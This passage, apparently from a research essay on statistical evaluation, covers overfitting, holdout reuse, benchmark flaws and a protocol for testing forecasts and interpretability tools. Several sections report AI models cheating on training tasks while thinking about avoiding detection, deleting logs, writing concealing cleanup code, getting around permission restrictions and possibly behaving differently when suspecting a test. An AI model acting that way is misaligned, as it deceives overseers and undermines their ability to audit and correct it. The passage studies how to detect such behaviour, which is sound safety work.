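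Each choice in an evaluation also multiplies the number of scores to pick from. Epoch AI compared eight curves, prepared the data in four ways and measured errors over five forecasting periods, which makes at least 160 scores for each measure of capability. It chose the six-month period in advance, which removed much of the freedom to pick a favorable score. To check how easily the winner changed, Epoch AI reran the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record for daily data. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

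A simple way to avoid the problem is to choose the version on one set of cases and score it on another. When METR measures time horizons, it uses a small set of development tasks to pick the software that runs a model, then makes six runs on each task in a larger test set. Separate test cases don't help, though, if 20 teams each test one useless method and only the luckiest team publishes, because readers then see the best of 20 results even though no team tried more than one version.

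### Reusing a held-out set

A held-out set loses its value if researchers keep checking results on it and adjusting their methods. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst has 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case has 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases.

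The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign on the training and held-out sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero on each. About one attribute in 20 passes by chance. She then builds a classifier that predicts the label by combining the votes of 500 of these attributes. It scores over 63% on the held-out set.

That figure results from many small errors adding up. An attribute that passes has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. Over 500 votes, this gives the correct label an average lead of 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. The total therefore favours the correct label 63% of the time on the held-out data, but the lead disappears on new data.

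Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called *Thresholdout*, which stands between the researcher and the held-out set:

1. The researcher submits a classifier, and the algorithm scores it on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, which the researcher already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
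4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the researcher learns very little about the held-out cases unless her classifier has overfitted the training data. In the simulation, which used a threshold of 0.04, the algorithm prevented overfitting to the held-out set.

Thresholdout's protection requires a lot of data. The number of held-out cases needed to guarantee answers within τ of the truth grows at least in proportion to 1/τ². For a tolerance of 0.02, that factor is 2,500, and the proof multiplies it by other large terms. The proof also assumes that the cases are independent. Thresholdout might suit a benchmark with many thousands of automatically generated cases, but it can't help someone testing forecasts on a dozen frontier models.

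A second algorithm gives only yes/no answers, such as whether a classifier's accuracy exceeds 70%. Ten such answers can lead the researcher to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different next steps. The chance that her next method looks good by luck is therefore at most 1,024 times the chance for a method fixed in advance. That limit is loose, but it shows why organisers should restrict how much feedback they give and how often.

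### Backtest overfitting in finance

Investors have a similar problem with trading strategies, which researchers can test on past prices with almost no effort. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) notes that even a simple rule comparing two moving averages of a price has at least five settings to adjust. Across thousands of securities, those settings allow billions of possible backtests. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) adds that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors can't tell how much of a result is luck.

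The usual measure of performance is the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of its returns. LeCompte, who summarised this research for investors, writes that trying 45 configurations on five years of data almost guarantees a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest, even if the expected ratio afterwards is zero. The formula for the best of n supports a weaker claim. Over five years, a useless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√5 = 0.45. The best of 45 should average 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is very close to 1, but the chance of reaching 1 is only about 44% if the configurations are independent.

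Bailey and colleagues propose evaluating a selection process by its *probability of backtest overfitting*, the probability that the strategy with the best results on the data used for selection ranks below the median on other data. The procedure described in the documentation for *pbo*, a function in the financial software library fynance, divides the record into 16 consecutive blocks and uses eight to pick the best strategy. It then ranks that strategy against the others on the remaining eight, and repeats both steps for all 12,870 ways of dividing the blocks. The probability is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median.

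*Backtesting and Validation*, a textbook chapter, says that Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability exceeds 5%. It also cites Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), who found that the usual requirement of two standard errors is too lenient because researchers have tested so many supposed predictors of returns. A simple correction for 20 attempts divides the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the requirement from about two standard errors to three.

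If all the strategies are equally good, the past winner will rank below the median about half the time, so a high probability of overfitting doesn't prove that they are useless. The probability can also be low when the winner is reliably better than the other candidates but still loses to persistence, so persistence should be one of the candidates.

The same procedure could test a choice between trend curves, using each curve's forecast errors in place of a strategy's returns, but the short record of frontier AI models is an obstacle. Bailey and colleagues reject ordinary held-out tests for short financial records, partly because such tests leave too little data for both fitting and testing. They cite a recommendation to use held-out tests only with at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of weekly trading, which is far longer than the record of frontier AI models.

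### Few models and many similar scores

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives updated horizons for 14 models released since 2023. Eleven of them, about four a year, were the best yet when they came out. These few cases are not independent, because developers use similar designs, train on much of the same public text and copy one another's methods.

A single change can therefore affect many models at once. Epoch AI attributes the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models, but notes that they arrived within a few months of heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation while models answer. Every later model reflects all three changes. A forecaster who correctly guessed that progress would speed up could do well on a dozen models because of that one guess.

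Testing each model on more benchmarks adds less information than it appears to. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) found that a general capability score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in METR's time horizons across 14 reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra has index scores of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. If n cases have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, it is:

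n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Forty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 40/32.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. The next table shows that adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

| Correlation | 40 benchmarks | 400 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
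| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

These correlations are illustrative. The relevant correlation is between a method's gains over its baseline on different benchmarks, not between the benchmark scores. Scores that all rise over time are highly correlated, but a forecaster's predictions can still be too high for one benchmark and too low for another. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between gains may therefore be well below 0.8, but five benchmarks in one year are too few to estimate it. Even at a correlation of 0.3, 40 benchmarks would provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

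The shortage is less severe for tests of explanations, because their cases come in many separate groups. CHIVE produced 1,294 filtered claims about Gemma, with several claims from some conversations. If each conversation supplied five claims, and gains within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the formula with n = 5 would count each group as about 2.3 independent claims and the whole set as nearly 590.

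### How many cases a small gain requires

The number of independent cases needed to detect a gain depends on how much the gain varies from case to case. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional 5% test, the number is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d² = 7.84 s²/d²

Here d is the true average gain and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference between the baseline's error and the method's. The test requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true gain must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that so that the result falls short by chance only 20% of the time.

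| True gain in Brier score | Independent cases needed if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |

At four record-setting models a year, collecting 441 cases would take more than a century, even if the models were independent. With 11 independent cases and the same variation, a gain would have to be about 0.13 or more to be detected at least 80% of the time. A researcher who tries 20 versions and applies the simple correction for multiple tests needs about 840 cases to detect a gain of 0.02.

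A test that is too small can hide a real gain or exaggerate it. If the true gain is 0.02, a test with 50 cases will usually find no significant gain, which readers may take as evidence that the method doesn't work. A significant result would require a measured gain of at least 0.042, more than twice the true gain. The table's numbers assume that s is known. A small pilot study can estimate s, but it should use different cases from the main test.

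### When the target is faulty

Even a carefully registered forecast can be hard to score if its target is measured imprecisely. On 7 April 2026, Donahue used general capability scores to predict that Claude Mythos would have a 16-hour time horizon. METR had tested an early version in March but had not yet published the result. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

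The interval was wide enough to include both a forecast of no change from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and a forecast of 50 hours, so it can't show that the original forecast was as accurate as it looks. On 12 April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had predicted that METR's intervals would be too wide to show that Mythos was significantly better than Opus 4.6.

METR's results also depend on its estimates of how long the hardest tasks take people. A rough calculation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting errors in estimated task lengths could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

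A target can also change after the forecast. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A forecast of 138 minutes for GPT-5 would have been exactly right on the old suite but 36% too low on the new one. Some forecasts can't be scored at all because METR doesn't measure every model. Its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

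Some benchmarks can mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

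The audit did not sample problems at random, so its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the total. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The 2025 survey's median forecast and the Elo-based forecast were both above that, so some of the forecasters' apparent overoptimism may have come from flaws in the benchmark. A hidden ceiling like this favours persistence over any method that predicts large gains.

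Models can exceed the ceiling if they have memorized original solutions that pass the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Forecasting the benchmark score therefore partly meant forecasting how much of the benchmark was in the models' training data.

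OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

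Some of these flaws raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests accept incomplete solutions. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. The automated review marked all but 531 of the benchmark's tasks as broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the marked tasks. Adding a fixed number of points to every model's score would not correct for this.

Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

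backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A forecast of which model would do best may therefore survive a correction that invalidates a forecast of its score. The 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath missed the outcome by 0.7 points, but that outcome came from the uncorrected problems. The benchmark was not accurate enough for such a small error to mean much.

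### Substitutes for frontier cases

Frontier models provide too few cases, so researchers use cases that are easier to produce. Each substitute requires an assumption about which results carry over to frontier models.

| Source of cases | Example | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Many small models | 270 transformers that label brackets | Gains on small networks to large ones |
| Archives of training runs | 682 runs with their learning curves | Gains on public runs to frontier training |
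| Generated counterfactual claims | 1,294 claims about Gemma | Gains on edits that can be tested to explanations that can't |
| Short-horizon questions | 6,402 questions in ForecastBench | Gains over days or months to gains over years |

Small models are useful because researchers can train hundreds of them and control how they differ, but those hundreds may represent only a few independent situations. Li and colleagues' 270 bracket models, for example, provided only six tests of whether internals predict behaviour in new settings. DataDecide's 300 comparisons involve only 25 corpora, so one unusual corpus affects 24 comparisons. Even many independent tests on small models would not provide direct evidence about frontier models, whose behaviour may depend on abilities that small models lack.

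Training archives contain runs done for practical reasons, often with larger models. They are also full of near-duplicates, which inflated one predictor's score in Zhao and colleagues' study. Archives may underrepresent failures, since people can choose what to share, and leading developers keep most of their runs private. A test on an archive usually involves predicting the rest of a run, so success is weak evidence about models whose training hasn't started.

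Investigators can use generated claims to test the model they want to understand, without assuming anything about larger models. But, as with CHIVE, the claims cover only explanations that someone can check by running the model.

Generated cases can contain shortcuts as well. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in a dataset generated from news reports. A method might do well by exploiting how the questions were written. Running a simple classifier on the question text helps to reveal such shortcuts before anyone tests a more complex method.

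Short-horizon questions produce prospective outcomes quickly, but many of them are similar. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. If a forecaster's gains on any two of those questions had a correlation of 0.05, all 3,220 would provide about as much evidence as 20 independent questions.

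Forecasting skill may also depend on how far ahead a method predicts. Persistence becomes less accurate over longer periods, so a method that can't beat it over a month might do so over a year. The reverse can happen if a method uses recent news well but predicts the longer trend poorly. Only longer forecasts can distinguish these cases, and a three-year record contains just three separate one-year periods. Starting a new one-year forecast every month gives more results, but consecutive forecasts share eleven months of events.

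Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each. If only the outcome dates change, one event, such as an election, can still affect every period. For AI forecasts, the arrival of reasoning models could have the same effect. Testing a method on periods before and after their arrival would cover at least two different situations, which a hundred questions about 2025 could not do.

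Researchers can partly test whether a gain carries over by measuring it at several model sizes or forecasting distances. If a tool's advantage over a transcript reader shrinks steadily as models grow from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, researchers should not expect an advantage at the frontier. A stable advantage would be more encouraging but would not guarantee one there. For explanations, researchers can then test generated claims about the frontier model itself. Forecasters can't do this because the models they want to predict do not exist yet.

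## What comparison would establish a real gain

People tend to rely on premises that are often false when they conclude that a method adds information because it beats a baseline, or that an explanation explains nothing because it fails to improve predictions.

### What a win shows

The argument from a win has three premises:

- The method predicted better than the baseline.
- The baseline was the best simple rule available.
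- The researchers did not overfit the test.

If all three hold, the method seems to have information that the baseline lacks. But the measured lead can be luck, especially when researchers tried many versions or had few independent cases.

The premise about the baseline is the hardest to establish, because nobody can list every simple rule. In Mayne and colleagues' study of self-explanations, for instance, a one-line warning that small edits often change nothing might have produced part of the gain. Researchers may not think of such a baseline until they understand why the explanations helped.

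Beating a baseline also doesn't show that an explanation is true. Suppose a model makes more arithmetic mistakes on German prompts, and a tool attributes the mistakes to the language. The real cause is that German writers use a comma as the decimal mark, as in 3,5, and the model misreads it. If half the test prompts are in German with commas and half are in English with points, and the model gets 70% of the German prompts wrong and 10% of the English ones, the tool's explanation predicts the mistakes well even though it names the wrong cause.

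Always predicting the overall rate of 40% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. An observer who believes the false explanation predicts 70% for German and 10% for English, and scores 0.15. The gain is real, because language does predict the mistakes on these prompts. But if the German prompts had points and the English ones had commas, the observer would score 0.51 and the baseline would still score 0.24. To find out whether an explanation is true, researchers need cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions.

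### What a loss shows

An explanation can be true without improving prediction, so losing to a baseline doesn't show that it explains nothing. The observer may already know enough to make the same prediction. Suppose a shop's chatbot refuses to discuss competitors because its instructions forbid it, and a tool correctly identifies that instruction as the cause. An observer who has read the instructions already expects the refusals to stop if someone deletes that line, so the tool's explanation doesn't improve their prediction.

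A test can also fail to show a gain because it has too few cases, or because nobody could have predicted the outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues found that minor changes to the prompt switched the main character's name from Sarah to Anna in some of the stories they collected. They filtered out cases like this because they did not expect researchers to be able to predict them from anything currently known about a model.

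Sometimes a test doesn't address the claim being made. CHIVE, for example, tests which features of a prompt cause a behaviour, so it can't test the claim that faulty training data caused Claude's Russian answers. To test that claim, researchers would have to retrain the model without the faulty data and see whether the Russian answers stopped.

If the test was large enough, a loss to the baseline still shows that the tool did not help this kind of observer predict this kind of outcome. A developer deciding whether to use the tool for that purpose may not need to know more.

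### A protocol in eight steps

1. *Fix the target and the decision it serves.* The researchers write down what they will predict, how they will measure it and who will use the result. They also set the smallest gain that would change the decision.
2. *Freeze the method and the baselines.* This includes prompts, settings and software versions. They freeze the measurement too. In CHIVE, for example, the yes/no question used to recognise a behaviour stays the same throughout an investigation, so the rates before and after each edit are comparable.
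3. *Equalise information and tuning.* The baseline gets the same transcript or past scores as the method, and the same tuning budget. For an interpretability tool, the researchers can add a *sham tool*, which returns genuine outputs from an unrelated transcript.
4. *Register the predictions.* They save them in a dated file, with the scoring rule, before anyone knows the outcomes.
5. *Select cases where the method and the baseline disagree.* They do this using only the predictions.
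6. *Score in pairs.* They compare the two errors on each case.
7. *Report uncertainty over independent units.* Several claims from one conversation, or several benchmarks in one year, may count as a single unit.
8. *Repeat on new models.*

Disagreements matter because the other cases reveal little about which predictor is better. If the baseline gives probability b, the method gives m and the outcome is y, the difference between their Brier scores is:

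(b − y)² − (m − y)² = (b − m)(b + m − 2y)

The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the difference is small whenever b and m are close. The researchers must also weight the average gain on disagreements by how often the predictors disagree. If they disagree on 15% of cases and the average gain on those cases is 0.10, those cases contribute only 0.015 to the overall gain.

The researchers compare the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain with the smallest useful gain they set at the start. If the whole interval is above that value, the method has shown a useful gain. If the whole interval is below it, there is no useful gain. If the interval includes it, the result is undecided.

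An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that a tool is useless. For example, CHIVE's null results rule out a useful gain only if the upper ends of their intervals fall below the smallest gain that would matter.

### An interpretability tool before a release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that sometimes gets around restrictions on its permissions. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) produces clues about why, and the developer must decide quickly whether to rely on them in its safety audit. METR (2026), for example, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only 10 business days for its pre-release tests.

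The developer's team can do much of the preparation on an earlier model. The team tunes the prompts for the NLA and the transcript reader with equal budgets, then freezes both sets. It also writes 2,000 different scenarios designed to lead a model to break a restriction, each with one proposed edit. One edit, for example, adds a line explaining that the restriction protects customers' data.

When the new model is ready, the team runs it on the original scenarios. A language model reads each transcript and estimates the probability that the planned edit to the scenario will change the rate of rule-breaking by at least 30 percentage points. It makes this prediction with the NLA, without it, and with the sham tool. The team registers all predictions before it runs any edited scenario.

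Suppose the predictions with and without the NLA differ by at least 0.2 in 300 of 2,000 scenarios. The team tests those 300 edits and another 300 chosen at random from the rest, then weights the results to represent all 2,000. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.35 among the first 300 and 0.08 among the rest, the confidence interval extends about 0.010 on either side of the estimate. If it chose all its edits at random, the team would have to test nearly 1,000 to be as precise.

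This calculation assumes that every scenario is independent. Karvonen and colleagues' set of 580 claims about Qwen3.5-397B in difficult situations came from 173 starting scenarios, so it probably contains fewer than 580 independent cases.

The table shows three possible results if the smallest useful gain is a 0.02 reduction in Brier score.

| Measured gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
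| 0.035 | 0.025 to 0.045 | Gain |
| 0.004 | −0.006 to 0.014 | No useful gain |
| 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 | Undecided |

If the team gets the result in the first row, it could use the NLA as evidence about similar rule-breaking, provided the NLA also beats the sham tool by a useful amount. If it gets the result in the second row, it should rely on transcripts and experiments. The gain in the last row is statistically significant but may be too small to matter, so the team could use the NLA to suggest hypotheses while testing more scenarios.

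### A one-year benchmark forecast

Suppose a government agency must decide in January 2027 whether to order harder cybersecurity tests. It will order them now if it expects the best score on an existing benchmark to reach 70% by the end of the year. The best score is currently 40%. A straight-line trend predicts 62% and a panel of experts predicts 75%, so the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

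The agency registers both forecasts, along with the benchmark version, the number of attempts allowed, the computing budget and the laboratory that will run the models in December. It also registers a persistence forecast, but the panel would beat that with any result above 57.5%, so the straight-line forecast is the harder test.

If a public forecasting site covers the same question, its forecast should be another baseline. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd's forecast, which makes it safe to show everyone that forecast. The agency should also avoid offering a prize for the best forecast. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

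Suppose the smallest useful gain is a reduction of 4 points in absolute error, and the measured score could be wrong by up to 3 points either way. If the outcome x falls between the two forecasts, the panel's gain over the line is:

(x − 62) − (75 − x) = 2x − 137

An error of 3 points in x changes the gain by 6 points. A score above 73.5% would therefore count as a gain for the panel, one below 67.5% as no useful gain, and one in between as undecided.

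Even a clear win would cover only one benchmark in one year. The agency could add more benchmarks and spend most of its measurement budget on those where the panel and the line disagree most. But gains on different benchmarks in the same year may not be independent, so the agency should count each year's average gain as one observation. If the panel's average gains over four years were 5, 9, −2 and 8 points, the mean would be 5 and the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 13. Because that interval includes zero, the agency still couldn't conclude that the panel is generally better, even though it won in three of the four years.

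The agency can't wait that long to decide about the tests. It could average the forecasts, or order the tests early if getting them late would be much worse than paying for them too soon.

### The missing comparison in system cards

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, observe that most interpretability case studies in system cards do not compare the tool's findings with what can be learned from the transcript alone. They recommend that developers state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool.

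According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the activation verbalizer it used, a model that describes activations in words, can make things up. Anthropic still treated a concept as solidly supported if it appeared consistently at many positions in the text.

That rule helps filter out random errors, but it doesn't replace a transcript-only comparison. If a transcript shows a model deleting its logs, descriptions of concealment may appear at many positions because the activations reflect the text. The rule alone doesn't establish whether a particular case study in the card included that comparison.

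Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLAs revealed thoughts about how to avoid detection. A reader with only the transcript might guess the same thing from the cheating. To test this, researchers could give the reader that transcript and others in which a model broke a rule by accident, and ask which models were trying to avoid detection. They would record the reader's answers before showing it the NLA's descriptions.

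Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used independent methods, including changes to the prompt, to corroborate their case studies from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the findings are true, but it doesn't show whether auditors needed the NLA to reach them. Testing that would require a comparison with auditors who had only the transcripts.

The summary of the Mythos Preview card also describes experiments in which Anthropic steered the model with emotion directions. Steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering toward negative ones reduced them. This is better evidence of a cause than a description of activations, but it doesn't show that measuring those directions helps predict what the model will do.

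Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model's cybersecurity and safety results with those of earlier Claude models. A transcript reader's answers would provide a similar reference point for interpretability findings.

### Cost, speed and questions nobody can check

Saving a dated file costs almost nothing, so most of the expense of registration is in producing the outcomes. A CHIVE evaluation run costs about $3,300 in Claude Opus fees, or $1.90 per completed investigation. That excludes the cost of running the target model and the researchers' own work, which included many rounds of reviewing flagged prompts by hand. Karvonen and colleagues think they could cut the cost of verification by 80% by using one judgement per investigation instead of five.

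Testing every claim in a system card against measured outcomes would take too long before a release, so a developer could test only the readings it cites as reasons for releasing the model. For benchmark forecasts, other people often measure the outcomes anyway, so the developer mainly has to wait.

A team can run a prospective test even if its methods change quickly, because it only has to freeze one version for the length of the test and can keep developing another. The result applies to the frozen version, and a substantially different version needs a new test. If the team plans to update its forecasts every month, it can register the update procedure and score each forecast as originally made.

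A developer who assumes that a result for one model applies to the next may be wrong, because two models can be similar overall and still differ on the behaviour that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises a similar assumption. Anthropic did not produce a new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, yet Opus 4.8 did better on two evaluations related to chemical and biological threats.

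Retesting can also become harder as models improve. With the same prompts and filters, CHIVE produced 1,497 usable claims about Qwen3-8B but only 1,076 about Qwen3.5-397B. This was because more capable models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Teams may need more prompts for each new generation.

The most serious objection is that some questions have no checkable answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use interpretability tools on exactly these questions in system cards, usually with caveats. Tests on checkable questions are only a proxy for how well the tools answer the uncheckable ones.

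Some claims that seem impossible to check have testable consequences. One example is a system card's claim that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. If the purpose was concealment, the model should write such code less often when told that a complete log exists elsewhere. If the model was only tidying up, the log should make little difference. Mentioning a log might also make the model more careful in general, so researchers would need to compare the effect on cleanup with the effect on unrelated rule-breaking.

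A tool's reading may be true and worth investigating even if nobody can find a testable consequence of it, but it can't then support a decision to release the model. When a reading implies a cause, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating it as suggestive evidence until such tools improve predictions in cases researchers can check.
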